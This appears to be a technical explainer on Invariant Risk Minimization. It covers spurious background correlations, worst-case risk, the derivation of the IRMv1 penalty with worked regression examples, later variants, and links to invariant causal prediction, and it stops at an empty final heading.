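# Invariant Risk Minimization: Predictors That Hold Across Environments, and How They Relate to Uniform Weighting Over Contexts

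## Why a low average error can hide a rule that fails elsewhere

Invariant Risk Minimization (IRM) is a principle for training machine-learning models on data from several sources. The aim is a model that relies only on patterns that hold in every source, in the hope that they will also hold where nobody has collected data yet. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) introduced the principle with a thought experiment about cows and camels.

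Suppose someone trains a neural network to tell photographs of cows from photographs of camels. Because of where people tend to take such pictures, most of the cows in the training set stand on green pasture and most of the camels on sand. The network makes few errors on these pictures but fails on easy pictures of cows on a sandy beach. It achieved its low error with a simple rule that labels green landscapes as cows and beige landscapes as camels.

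Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, ran photographs of cows through a commercial image-recognition service. For a cow on an Alpine pasture, the service returned "cow" with 99% confidence. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels described the water and the shore but not the animal, and for another seaside cow it returned "mammal" but not "cow". Three pictures are weak evidence, but the paper also measured the problem using pictures from camera traps, which are heat- or motion-triggered cameras that biologists leave in the wild. Each camera stays in one place, so its background hardly changes. The team trained a classifier on pictures from ten locations in the American Southwest, then tested it at those locations on other days and at nine new locations in the same region, with the same species. It misclassified 19.06% of the pictures from familiar locations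 and 41.04% of those from new ones. Cropping each picture to a box around the animal reduced these error rates to 8.14% and 19.56%, so the rate at new locations was still more than double. Either the small amount of background left in the box still has a large effect, or other differences between locations, such as lighting, also cause errors.

More recent models have the same weakness, though its size is hard to measure. *Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) tested CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with text, on objects from 33 categories that an image-editing model had placed on twenty new backgrounds, such as beaches and kitchens. CLIP's accuracy fell by 23.78 percentage points on average, but it barely changed for some categories and fell by more than 50 points for others. The same paper found that background wasn't the main cause of error on an earlier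 benchmark of animals in usual and unusual settings. Reliance on the background explained only about 7% of CLIP's errors there, while confusion between look-alike animals explained about 60%. *Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (Lin, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 4,698 questions about images that break expectations, such as a black banana or a boat in a bathroom. The best model answered about 60% correctly, compared with 96.04% for people. Odd backgrounds are only one of the five kinds of surprise in that test, so it measures reliance on familiar patterns in general.

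### Risk, environments and contexts

Stating the problem exactly takes a few definitions. An *environment*, written $e$, is one setting in which somebody collected data, with its own joint distribution of inputs and labels. All the cow and camel photographs from one country could form an environment. A *predictor* $f$ takes a photograph and returns a guess, and a *loss* $\ell$ scores that guess against the true label. In the simplest case the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The *risk* of a predictor in an environment is its expected loss there:

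$$R^e(f) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(X^e), Y^e)\big]$$

Here $X^e$ is a photograph from environment $e$, and $Y^e$ is its label. With the simple loss, the risk is the share of that country's photographs that the predictor mislabels.

A *context*, written $C$, is an attribute of an example that does not define its label. Grass and sand are contexts, since a cow on sand is still a cow. An environment, such as a country, will normally contain photographs in both contexts, but how often each animal appears on grass or on sand varies from country to country.

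A *spurious feature* is one whose statistical link with the label changes between environments. For recognizing cows, the greenness of a photograph is spurious if cows appear on grass more often in one country than in another. Greenness would be an excellent clue if cows were always on grass, so it is not a bad clue in itself.

*Empirical risk minimization* (ERM), the standard way to train a model, pools all the training data and chooses the predictor with the lowest average loss on the pool. A small calculation shows how ERM can lead a model to tell cows from camels by the landscape instead of the animal's shape. Suppose the training photographs come from two countries of equal size, each with as many camels as cows. In the first country, 80% of cows stand on grass and 80% of camels on sand. In the second, both figures are 90%. Arjovsky and colleagues use the same proportions for cows. Suppose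 also that dust and distance obscure the animals, so that judging by shape gives the wrong answer in 18% of photographs in every country. Now add a third country, absent from the training data, where only 10% of cows stand on grass and only 10% of camels on sand.

| Rule | Error, first country | Error, second country | Average on training data | Error, third country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go by the landscape | 20% | 10% | 15% | 90% |
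| Go by the animal's shape | 18% | 18% | 18% | 18% |

ERM selects the landscape because its error is 15%, against 18% for the other clue. Using both clues does not change this if their errors are independent. When the two disagree, the landscape is right more often, so the rule with the fewest mistakes on the pool always follows the landscape. Testing on photographs held back from the same pool would not reveal the problem, because the error there would also be 15%.

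That check measures *in-distribution* generalization, where new examples come from the same process as the old ones. Arjovsky (2021), in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, gives the example of a translation program that learns from United Nations documents and then translates new ones. If ordinary users send it their own, more colloquial sentences, the distribution has changed and the problem becomes *out-of-distribution* (OOD) generalization, as in the example of the cow on the beach.

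For this second kind of problem Arjovsky and colleagues replace the average with a maximum:

$$R^{\text{OOD}}(f) = \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}} R^e(f)$$

This is the worst-case risk over $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$, the set of all environments in which the predictor should work, including the few that supplied training data. If that set consists of the three countries in the table, the worst-case risk is 90% for the landscape rule and 18% for the shape rule, which reverses the ranking from ERM.

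Nobody can compute this maximum, because most of the environments it covers have supplied no data. Bühlmann (2020), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, describes a case where the data come from ten countries and the predictions have to work in all the others. Arjovsky and colleagues also include hypothetical environments, even one where somebody has switched off the Sun. If a new environment may differ from the old ones in any way, no training data can help, and Arjovsky states in his thesis that the problem has no solution without assumptions. The choice of which environments to include therefore matters a great deal. For example, the shape rule would also fail if the set included a country where cows look like camels.

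### How a model can fit the exceptions and learn nothing from them

The training data contain some cows on sand, which the landscape rule gets wrong. For a network that trains until it makes no mistakes, these exceptions sometimes, but not always, force it to learn the shape of the animal. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) works out when this happens.

In this set-up, each example has a part that depends on the animal, a part that depends on the background, and a part that is noise unique to that example. Background and label agree in 90% of the training examples but in only half of the test examples. The background signal is also stronger than the animal signal, so the model learns it first. Without the noise, the model then encounters training examples where background and label disagree, and shifts its weight to the animal until it classifies everything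 correctly, including new examples.

With the noise present, the model can instead use the quirks of each individual cow on sand to memorize that the picture shows a cow. Training error then falls to zero, so training no longer pushes the model to learn what a cow looks like. The paper proves that, for a linear model with many noise dimensions and a strong enough background signal, the prediction on a new example then follows the background, which is right half the time on the balanced test data. In this set-up, the correlation with the background does lasting damage only to a model with enough capacity to memorize, which large neural networks generally have.

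The gap also appears in real datasets. Bayat and colleagues report ERM's average and worst-group accuracy on two standard image collections, where a group is a combination of a label and a context or similar attribute. On Waterbirds, which tests whether a bird classifier relies on the background, ERM reaches 97.3% on average and 72.6% on the worst group. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, it reaches 95.6% and 47.2%. The average stays high because the worst group is small.

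### What shuffling throws away

Finding the worst group in this way requires a record of each picture's context. IRM instead uses a record of which source each example came from, which standard practice discards. Most learning algorithms assume that training and test examples come independently from one distribution, and practitioners make this assumption true by shuffling all the data before splitting it. In slides on IRM, *Learning Representations using Causal Invariance*, Bottou (2020) objects, "Nature does not shuffle the data. We do!" Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of MNIST, the best-known dataset of handwritten digits. The original digits came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST shuffled them carefully so that the training and test sets would contain similar mixes of writers.

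In the first country in the table, 80% of the photographs with grass show a cow, and in the second, 90% do. Among photographs where the animal's shape looks like a cow's, 82% show a cow in both countries. Keeping the countries separate reveals that the link between grass and cows differs between them, while the link between shape and cows is the same. Shuffling the photographs into one pool hides this, leaving only the overall figures of 85% for grass and 82% for shape, so grass looks like the better clue. Splitting the pool in two at random doesn't recover this information, because each half has the same 85% and 82%.

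The data from both training countries support the landscape rule to some extent, and neither country contains anything like the third, where the rule fails. The only evidence against relying on grass is the difference between 80% and 90%. In principle, that difference is enough to show that the link depends on where the pictures come from, and so might weaken or reverse elsewhere.

A second example in Bottou's slides is a program that detects whether a person in an image is making a phone call. In still photographs, a person near a phone is usually on the phone, because people choose that moment to photograph. Film has the same bias, but it also includes the frames just before and after the call. Being near a phone is therefore correlated with calling in both sources, but less strongly in film.

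The method needs sources that differ. If cows had stood on grass 90% of the time in both countries, the data would have given no reason to trust shape over grass. Splitting a dataset into environments after it has been collected is also risky. Arjovsky and colleagues note that splitting on an arbitrary variable can produce environments that look different but also introduce new spurious links, or destroy the stable link that the split was meant to reveal.

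### Structural equations, interventions and the origins of IRM

The IRM paper uses a tool from the study of causation to define which environments could arise. A *structural equation model* has one equation for each variable, which computes that variable from its direct causes plus random noise. In a toy model of the photographs, the label could depend on the animal's shape plus occasional labeling errors, and the landscape could depend on the kind of animal plus chance. An *intervention* replaces one or more of the equations and leaves the rest unchanged. If a farmer drives every animal onto the beach before the photographer arrives, the equation for the landscape becomes "always sand". The equation for the label doesn't change, so shape predicts the label as well as before, but the landscape no longer helps predict it. Each such intervention produces a new joint distribution, which is a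 new environment.

Bühlmann traces the observation that causal relationships stay the same when other things change to the economist Trygve Haavelmo in 1943. Much later, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen reasoned in the other direction, from stability to causes, in *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (2015, published in a statistics journal in 2016). Their method, invariant causal prediction, looks for sets of variables whose relationship with the target is the same in every environment, and uses them to identify likely causes.

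This approach works when the data arrive as a list of meaningful variables, such as the activity levels of genes. A photograph arrives as pixels, and no single pixel causes the label "cow". The search also grows exponentially with the number of variables. IRM was meant to address both problems. The model learns its own features from the raw input, and IRM looks for features for which the same classifier is optimal in every training environment.

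David Lopez-Paz, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, has since made the idea the subject of a book. *The Invariance Principle* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) presents it as a general rule for inquiry, which Penguin Random House quotes as "frame your problem so its answer matches across circumstances". The book treats the IRM family of algorithms as the practical form of that rule and applies the rule to language models, fairness, physics and metaphysics. In *Against All Likelihood*, an essay from December 2026, Lopez-Paz concedes, though, that there was limited empirical evidence that IRM trains better models than ERM.

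## The IRM objective and the version that can be trained

IRM splits a model into two parts. A *feature extractor* $\Phi$ turns the raw input, such as a photograph, into features, and a *classifier* $w$ turns the features into a prediction. The predictor, $w\circ\Phi$, applies $\Phi$ first and then $w$. In a neural network, $w$ is usually the last layer and $\Phi$ is everything before it. $w$ is called a classifier even in regression, where the prediction is a number.

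Suppose that researchers in several countries receive the same features, and each group trains the best possible classifier on its own photographs. IRM accepts the features only if all the groups could have ended up with the same classifier. Among the models that pass this test, it selects the one with the lowest total risk. Arjovsky and colleagues write this as a problem with two levels:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad R^e(w\circ\Phi)\le R^e(w'\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } w' \text{ and every } e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}$$

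Here $\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}$ is the set of training environments, and $w'$ is any classifier that takes the same features as input. A pair that meets the constraint is an *invariant predictor*. Without the constraint, the problem would be ERM with every environment weighted equally.

### What the constraint means for the features

With squared error, the best prediction for an example with feature value $h$ is the average label of all such examples in that environment. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the best prediction is the actual share of each label among them. One classifier can therefore be optimal in two environments $e$ and $e'$ exactly when

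$$\mathbb{E}[Y^e\mid\Phi(X^e)=h]=\mathbb{E}[Y^{e'}\mid\Phi(X^{e'})=h]$$

for every feature value $h$ that occurs in both. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, prove this for squared error and for the two-class form of cross-entropy, with no restriction on the classifier.

In the cow and camel photographs, a $\Phi$ that keeps only the landscape fails the test, because an animal on grass is a cow 80% of the time in one country and 90% in the other. Keeping only the animal's shape passes, because the link between shape and species is the same in both countries. Keeping both clues fails. If their errors are independent, a cow-shaped animal on grass is a cow 94.8% of the time in the first country and 97.6% in the second. A $\Phi$ that discards everything also passes, since half the animals are cows in either country. Minimizing the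 sum of risks then selects shape over this empty $\Phi$, because shape predicts better.

This result depends on the loss. If the risk only counts mistakes, "grass means cow" is the best landscape-based rule in both countries, so the landscape satisfies the invariance constraint. Squared error and cross-entropy exclude the landscape because they also depend on how confident each prediction is, and the right confidence differs between the countries.

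Whether the invariance constraint excludes the landscape also depends on whether the same feature values occur in both countries. If each country's photographs carried its own watermark, and $\Phi$ kept the watermark together with the landscape, no feature value would occur in both. A single classifier could then assign "cow" a probability of 80% for grass with the first watermark and 90% for grass with the second, so $\Phi$ could keep the landscape and still satisfy the constraint.

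For cross-entropy and unrestricted classifiers, Lopez-Paz writes the constraint as a conditional independence:

$$Y\perp E\mid\Phi(X)$$

Here $E$ is the environment, treated as a random variable. Once the features are known, the country a photograph came from adds no information about the label. Squared error requires only that the average label for given features be the same in every environment, so the spread of labels may differ.

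### An example with one cause and one effect

Arjovsky and colleagues use a small regression problem, their Example 1, to test each idea. It has three equations, in which $s$ is a variance that changes between environments:

$$X_1\leftarrow\mathcal{N}(0,s),\qquad Y\leftarrow X_1+\mathcal{N}(0,s),\qquad X_2\leftarrow Y+\mathcal{N}(0,1)$$

The task is to predict $Y$ from $X_1$ and $X_2$. One could think of $X_1$ as rainfall, $Y$ as the level of a river and $X_2$ as the reading of a gauge in the river, all measured as deviations from their averages. Rain raises the river, and the river moves the gauge. The two training environments have $s=10$ and $s=20$. Least squares gives these coefficients:

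| Inputs | Coefficients | At $s=10$ | At $s=20$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ alone | $1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $X_2$ alone | $s/(s+\tfrac12)$ | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | $1/(s+1)$ and $s/(s+1)$ | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 |

The last row follows from the amount of noise in each clue. $X_1$ differs from $Y$ by noise of variance $s$, and $X_2$ by noise of variance 1, so the best mixture gives $X_2$ $s$ times the weight of $X_1$. Only the regression on $X_1$ has a coefficient that does not depend on the environment. It passes the test for squared error because the average of $Y$ given $X_1$ is always $X_1$. It would not satisfy the independence condition, because the variance of $Y$ around $X_1$ is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other.

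### From a constraint to a penalty

The two-level problem is hard to solve directly. Checking one candidate $\Phi$ means solving a separate training problem in every environment, and even a small change to $\Phi$ changes all of these problems. Each problem may also have many solutions, and IRM needs one that they all share. Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?*, note that two-level problems are significantly harder when the inner problems may have many solutions than when each has only one.

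Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replaced the constraint with a penalty:

$$\sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} R^e(w\circ\Phi)+\lambda\,\mathbb{D}(w,\Phi,e)$$

The function $\mathbb{D}$ measures how far $w$ is from being optimal in environment $e$, and $\lambda\ge 0$ sets how heavily the objective penalizes this. The rest of the derivation is about choosing a $\mathbb{D}$ that gradient descent can minimize.

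An obvious candidate is the squared distance between $w$ and the best classifier for that environment. For a linear classifier with squared error, the best one has a formula:

$$w^e_\Phi=\mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(X^e)\Phi(X^e)^\top\big]^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(X^e)Y^e\big]$$

Example 1 shows why this candidate fails. Let the features be $X_1$ and $cX_2$, so that $c$ controls how much of the gauge reading gets through, and let $w=(1,0)$, which uses only $X_1$. At $c=0$ this classifier is optimal and the distance is zero. For any other $c$, the best classifier compensates for the shrunken second feature with a larger coefficient, $s/(c(s+1))$. The squared distance is then

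$$\left(\frac{s}{s+1}\right)^2\left(1+\frac{1}{c^2}\right)$$

With $s=10$, the distance is about 83 at $c=0.1$ and levels off at about 0.83 for large $c$. It grows without limit as $c$ approaches zero, but is zero at $c=0$. A training method that reduces the distance in small steps would therefore increase $c$, moving away from the right answer.

The trouble comes from the matrix inverse, so Arjovsky and colleagues removed it. A classifier is optimal for squared error when it solves the *normal equations*, $\mathbb{E}[\Phi\Phi^\top]\,w=\mathbb{E}[\Phi Y]$. The new penalty is the squared gap between the two sides:

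$$\mathbb{D}_{\text{lin}}(w,\Phi,e)=\Big\|\mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(X^e)\Phi(X^e)^\top\big]w-\mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(X^e)Y^e\big]\Big\|^2$$

In the same example this equals $s^2c^2$, a smooth curve with its lowest point at $c=0$.

### Why the classifier can be the number 1

Multiplying every feature by a small number $\gamma$ and dividing $w$ by $\gamma$ leaves all predictions the same but multiplies the new penalty by $\gamma^2$. Training could therefore drive the penalty toward zero just by rescaling.

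Keeping $w$ constant closes the loophole and, in principle, loses no generality. For any invertible map $\Psi$, the predictor $w\circ\Phi$ equals $(w\circ\Psi^{-1})\circ(\Psi\circ\Phi)$, so a change in the features can make up for any change in the classifier. We can therefore fix any non-zero $w$ in advance and search only for features on which that $w$ is optimal in every environment.

Then $w=(1,0,\dots,0)$ is as good as any other choice, although it ignores every feature except the first. With this $w$, $\Phi$ only needs to output a single number, the prediction itself, and $w$ becomes the number 1. Arjovsky and colleagues call this an apparent paradox and resolve it for linear models with a theorem.

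In a linear model, $\Phi$ is a matrix and $w$ a vector, and together they give one vector of coefficients, $v=\Phi^\top w$. In Example 1, $v$ would be the weights on $X_1$ and $X_2$. If the risks are convex and differentiable, the theorem states that one can split $v$ into a $\Phi$ and a $w$ that is optimal in every environment if and only if

$$v\cdot\nabla R^e(v)=0\quad\text{for every environment } e$$

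If $w$ is optimal on top of $\Phi$, the gradient of the risk with respect to $w$ is zero, so $\Phi\,\nabla R^e(v)=0$. Multiplying by $w^\top$ gives the condition. Conversely, suppose the condition holds. Let $\Phi$ have the single row $v^\top$ and let $w=1$. The gradient with respect to $w$ is then $v\cdot\nabla R^e(v)$, which is zero, and because the risk is convex, $w=1$ is a minimum.

The quantity $v\cdot\nabla R^e(v)$ is the rate at which the risk changes at $t=1$ when all predictions are multiplied by a common factor $t$. A linear predictor therefore satisfies this condition if scaling all its predictions up or down would not lower the risk in any environment. With squared error, each environment's condition confines $v$ to the surface of an ellipsoid, and the solutions are the points where all these surfaces meet. The set of solutions can have separate pieces, one of which contains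 $v=0$, so the result of training can depend on the starting point.

Kamath and colleagues state the corresponding result for a nonlinear $\Phi$ with squared error or two-class cross-entropy. Linear classifiers on any number of features admit exactly the same predictors as the single number 1. These include every predictor that passes the test with unrestricted classifiers, but they can also include others, which cause the known failures of the scalar penalty.

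The last step extends the penalty from squared error to other losses. With $w=1$, the gap in the normal equations is half the derivative of the squared-error risk with respect to $w$. A derivative of this kind exists for any differentiable loss, so Arjovsky and colleagues used it as the general definition. The result is IRMv1:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\Big\|\nabla_{w|w=1.0}\,R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\Big\|^2$$

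If the loss is convex in the prediction, the risk is a convex function of the single factor $w$ even when $\Phi$ is a deep network, so a zero derivative at $w = 1$ means that 1 is the best factor. When the model has several outputs, such as one per class, the same factor multiplies all of them.

The IRMv1 penalty is a much weaker test than the original constraint, because it checks one number per environment, while the unrestricted constraint compares environments at every feature value. For example, a model that always outputs zero has no penalty even if the average label is far from zero, because scaling zero changes nothing. Arjovsky and colleagues rely on the risk term to reject such models, and they leave open whether other non-invariant predictors could have both low risk and a low penalty.

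### Estimating the penalty from samples

The penalty is the square of an expected value, which training estimates from a small random sample of examples, a *minibatch*. Squaring the estimate gives too large a result on average, because the sampling error is also squared. For example, if the true derivative is zero and the estimate is equally often $+1$ and $-1$, the squared estimate is always 1. Arjovsky and colleagues avoid this by multiplying estimates from two independent minibatches. In the same example, the product is equally often $+1$ and $-1$, so it averages to the correct value of zero.

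```
repeat until training ends:
    total = 0
    for each training environment e:
        draw two separate minibatches A and B from e
        g_A = derivative of the mean loss of w·Φ(x) on A, at w = 1
        g_B = derivative of the mean loss of w·Φ(x) on B, at w = 1
        risk = mean loss of Φ(x) on A and B together
        total = total + risk + λ · g_A · g_B
    change Φ by a small step that lowers total
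```

The final step needs second derivatives because $g_A$ and $g_B$ are already derivatives and depend on $\Phi$. In the sample code published with the 2019 paper, the risk has a weight of 0.00001 and the penalty a weight of 1, which amounts to $\lambda=100{,}000$.

*Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) instead squares the derivative for each example and then averages. This makes the penalty linear in the data distribution, so one can compute it for hypothetical mixtures of environments, but label noise now counts as a lack of invariance. In Example 1, the rule $\hat Y=X_1$ has a penalty of zero under IRMv1 but $4s^2$ under this alternative, or 400 when $s=10$.

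Batch size also has some effect on accuracy. Zhang and colleagues point out that most work on IRM had followed the original experiments and used the full training set at every step. On a dataset of handwritten digits with color as a built-in shortcut, smaller batches raised IRMv1's average accuracy across varied test environments from 67.13% to 68.33%. The average for IRMv0, a variant that trains $w$ along with $\Phi$, rose from 65.39% to 68.37%. Training $w$ reopens the scaling loophole in principle, but with small batches IRMv0 did as well as IRMv1.

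### Solving the example

For a rule $\hat Y=aX_1+bX_2$ in Example 1, the risk under squared error is

$$R^s(a,b)=s(1-a-b)^2+s(1-b)^2+b^2$$

Setting the derivative of the risk under a common scaling of $a$ and $b$ to zero gives

$$s\big[(a+b)(1-a-b)+b(1-b)\big]=b^2$$

In a single environment, infinitely many rules satisfy this equation, including all three least-squares regressions fitted there. A second environment rules out almost all of them. Going from $s=10$ to $s=20$ doubles the left side but leaves the right side unchanged, so both sides must be zero. Therefore $b=0$, and the bracket reduces to $a(1-a)=0$, so $a$ is either 0 or 1. The total risk is 60 for $a=0$, which always predicts zero, and 30 for $a=1$. IRM therefore selects $\hat Y=X_1$, which does not use the gauge.

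ERM on the pooled data behaves as if $s$ were 15 and gives the rule $(1/16,\,15/16)$, which relies almost entirely on the gauge. Its total risk is only 1.875. Weighting the two environments differently would hardly change the reliance on the gauge, since the coefficient on $X_2$ is at least 10/11 for every mixture of them.

For the pooled rule, the derivative is $+0.586$ at $s=10$ and $-0.586$ at $s=20$, so smaller predictions would lower the risk in the first environment and larger ones would lower it in the second. These derivatives cancel exactly in the pooled risk, but IRMv1 squares them before adding, which gives a penalty of 0.687. The rule $\hat Y=X_1$ has no penalty, but its risk is 28.125 higher, so it has the lower IRMv1 loss only if $\lambda$ exceeds $28.125/0.687$, or about 41.

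Beating the pooled rule is not the same as being the best rule, however. These are the rules with the lowest IRMv1 loss at several values of $\lambda$:

| $\lambda$ | Weight on $X_1$ | Weight on $X_2$ | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pooled rule) | 0.063 | 0.938 | 1.9 |
| 41 | 0.614 | 0.575 | 7.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.918 | 0.235 | 18.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.977 | 0.115 | 23.8 |
| 100,000 | 0.994 | 0.055 | 26.9 |
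| No limit | 1 | 0 | 30 |

At $\lambda=41$ the best rule still gives the two variables about equal weight. After that, each tenfold increase in $\lambda$ only about halves the weight on $X_2$. A small weight $b$ on $X_2$ lowers the total risk by about $60b$, while the penalty, with the best matching choice of $a$, is only about $0.8\lambda b^4$. For small enough $b$ the gain always outweighs the penalty, so the best rule still relies on the gauge somewhat at any finite $\lambda$. Even a small weight can cause a large error. One of the environments that Arjovsky and colleagues consider sets $X_2$ to $10^6$, as a broken gauge might, and there the rule for $\lambda=100{,}000$ would be wrong by about 55,000.

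In *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, Wang, He and Cui (2026) found a related pattern using the physics of phase transitions. In their model, a feature's influence is the product of two trained parameters, as in a two-layer network. Penalties whose lowest-order term in these parameters is second-order can eliminate a shortcut completely at a finite strength, while those whose lowest-order term is fourth-order, including IRMv1's, shrink it steadily but never remove it. Their simulations and a test on handwritten digits matched these predictions.

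Simply raising $\lambda$ carries a different risk, that training settles on the model that always outputs zero, which also has no penalty. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) reports results for IRMv1 on one regression and three classification tasks. With the ordinary penalty, training and test loss were both 0.69 on all three classification tasks. That is $\ln 2$, the loss of a model that always predicts 50%, so training had probably settled on the zero model. With an augmented Lagrangian, a method that adjusts the strength of each constraint during training, the test loss on those tasks was between 0.47 and 0.69. On the regression task, the test loss fell from 1.00 to 0.62, compared with 1.37 for ERM and 0.46 for an oracle.

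### The penalty as total variation

*Invariant Risk Minimization Is A Total Variation Model* (Lai and Wang, 2024) connects IRMv1 to *total variation*, an older tool from signal processing. The total variation of a smooth function $f$ is $\int|\nabla f|$, which measures how much $f$ changes over its whole domain. Engineers use it to remove noise from an image by finding a similar image with little total variation. A related method uses the squared gradient, $\int|\nabla f|^2$. IRMv1's penalty is also a sum of squared gradients, in this case of the risk with respect to the classifier.

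To make the connection exact, Lai and Wang let the classifier depend on the environment and assign a probability to each environment. An average over environments then becomes an average over classifiers:

$$\min_\Phi\ \mathbb{E}_w\Big[R(w\circ\Phi)+\lambda\,\big|\nabla_w R(w\circ\Phi)\big|^2\Big]$$

Most of the conditions for Lai and Wang's theorem are technical, but one is substantial. It requires that the environment affect the risk only through the classifier and not through $\Phi$, which comes close to assuming that $\Phi$ already extracts invariant features. Lai and Wang defend this condition by arguing that training is supposed to find such a $\Phi$. The theorem therefore describes the goal of IRM better than it describes how training reaches it. It also requires $w$ to vary again, whereas IRMv1 keeps it at 1 in every environment.

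Lai and Wang propose a new penalty that replaces the average of the squared gradients with the square of their average size. For two environments with gradients of 0 and 1, the penalty falls from 0.5 to 0.25. The idea draws on image processing, where penalizing the integral of the absolute slope preserves sharp edges better than penalizing the integral of the squared slope. If a function rises steadily by 1 over a distance $d$, the first integral is 1 however small $d$ is, but the second is $1/d$, which grows as the edge gets sharper. Lai and Wang argue that the unsquared form would likewise favor a risk that stays flat across environments except for a few jumps. Both versions of the penalty are zero only if every gradient is zero, so the same predictors count as invariant and only the size of the penalty on the others changes.

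In eight classification comparisons with known environments, six of them simulated, the new penalty improved on IRM's accuracy in the worst environment by only 0.2 to 2.2 percentage points. In seven of the eight, the gain was smaller than the standard deviation over ten runs.

Lai and Wang also prove that no single value of $\lambda$ makes their objective equal to the worst-case risk for every $\Phi$. A suitable $\lambda$ exists for each $\Phi$, but it has to make up the difference between the average risk and the worst risk over all environments, so computing it requires already knowing the worst-case risk.

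Wang, Lai and Zhong (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Total Variation Based Invariant Risk Minimization*, train $\lambda$ instead. A small neural network takes the parameters of $\Phi$ as input and outputs $\lambda$. Training adjusts this network to maximize the penalty and adjusts $\Phi$ to minimize the sum of risk and penalty. With the original squared penalty, this raised mean accuracy by 1.1 to 2.3 points over IRM on four classification tasks.

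The paper proves that the procedure converges if the steps shrink quickly enough. But under that schedule the total length of all steps is finite, so the parameters would converge whatever the objective is, and the proof does not show that they converge to a solution. The theory also assumes bounded parameters, which keep $\lambda$ finite. If $\lambda$ could grow without limit, any predictor with a non-zero gradient in some environment would have an infinite loss, and the penalty would become a hard constraint again.

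## The causal argument, and the theorems that support it

In the river example, IRM selected the rule that uses a cause of the river's level, the rainfall, and ignores an effect of it, the gauge reading. Arjovsky and colleagues argue that IRM should favor causes in general, for two reasons:

1. The mechanism that produces $Y$ from its direct causes stays the same when an intervention changes something else.
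2. The statistical link between $Y$ and its effects can change under such an intervention.

If both premises hold, a predictor that stays optimal under every such intervention must use only the direct causes of $Y$. For example, if a technician recalibrates the gauge, rain still raises the river by the same amount, but a given reading now corresponds to a different river level.

### Which interventions count

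The argument needs a limit on what may change, because no predictor survives a change in the mechanism it relies on. Arjovsky and colleagues call an intervention *valid* if it meets three conditions:

- No variable becomes its own cause, directly or through other variables.
- The average of $Y$ for given values of its direct causes, written $\mathbb{E}[Y\mid \mathrm{Pa}(Y)]$, stays the same.
- The variance of $Y$ around that average stays within a finite range.

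The set $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ contains every environment that valid interventions can produce. A drought and a broken gauge are both valid interventions on the river. A new dam is not, because it changes the river level that the same rain produces.

These conditions are looser than those of Peters and colleagues, whose basic method requires the noise in $Y$ to have the same distribution everywhere. IRM lets the amount of noise vary within a finite range. This variation doesn't affect the best prediction, but unlimited noise would give every predictor an infinite worst-case risk.

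Arjovsky and colleagues claim that, over all valid interventions, a predictor is invariant if and only if it has the lowest possible worst-case risk, and if and only if it predicts the average of $Y$ given its direct causes. They do not give a proof. In *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020), Ahuja, Wang and colleagues proved part of the claim for squared error.

Their proof assumes that the average of $Y$ given some features $Z$ is the same function $m(Z)$ in every environment, and that the variance around it is always $\xi^2$. The predictor $m(Z)$ then has a risk of $\xi^2$ in every environment. The proof also assumes that in at least one environment, the rest of the input adds no information about $Y$ once $Z$ is known, as when a broken gauge shows random numbers. No predictor can have a risk below $\xi^2$ there, so none can have a lower worst-case risk than $m(Z)$. The constant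 variance rules out the river example, but the same reasoning works with changing noise if the gauge fails in the noisiest environment.

### Testing subsets of variables

Invariant causal prediction, the method of Peters and colleagues, has three steps:

1. For every subset of the variables, test whether a regression of $Y$ on that subset has the same coefficients and the same distribution of errors in all environments.
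2. Keep every subset that the test does not reject.
3. Report only the variables that appear in all the remaining subsets.

In one example from gene-knockout experiments, the activity of one gene varied more in the knockout data than in the ordinary data. The empty subset, which predicts the same value every time, therefore failed the test. Once a second gene's activity was taken into account, the two sets of data no longer differed significantly, so the second gene remained a possible cause.

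If each test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis at most 5% of the time, the true set of causes survives with a probability of at least 95%. The final list contains only the variables that all surviving subsets share, so whenever the true set survives, every variable on the list is a true cause. The method is therefore guaranteed to report a false cause at most 5% of the time. With a single environment, the empty subset always fits, so the method correctly reports nothing.

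In a linear system with Gaussian noise, all the causes of $Y$ can be found if, for each variable other than $Y$, there is an environment where an experimenter has set that variable alone to a value other than its usual average. If one cause depends directly on all the others, a single intervention on that cause is enough, except for coincidental values of the coefficients.

Peters and colleagues also explain that one may create environments by splitting a single dataset, as long as the variable used for the split is not a direct or indirect effect of $Y$. The river data could therefore be split by season but not by gauge reading. On days with high readings, the river tends to be higher than one would predict from the rain alone, so splitting by reading would distort the relationship that the method is meant to find.

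With 20 variables there are 1,048,576 subsets to test. Assuming that $Y$ has at most three direct causes reduces this to 1,351. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (2025) analyzes the difficulty in terms of NP-hardness, which is usually taken to mean that no algorithm will be fast in every case.

A small picture of 28 by 28 pixels has about $10^{236}$ subsets of pixels, but no fixed subset keeps the cow's shape and leaves out the landscape, because the cow's position changes from one photograph to the next.

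### Invariance without causes

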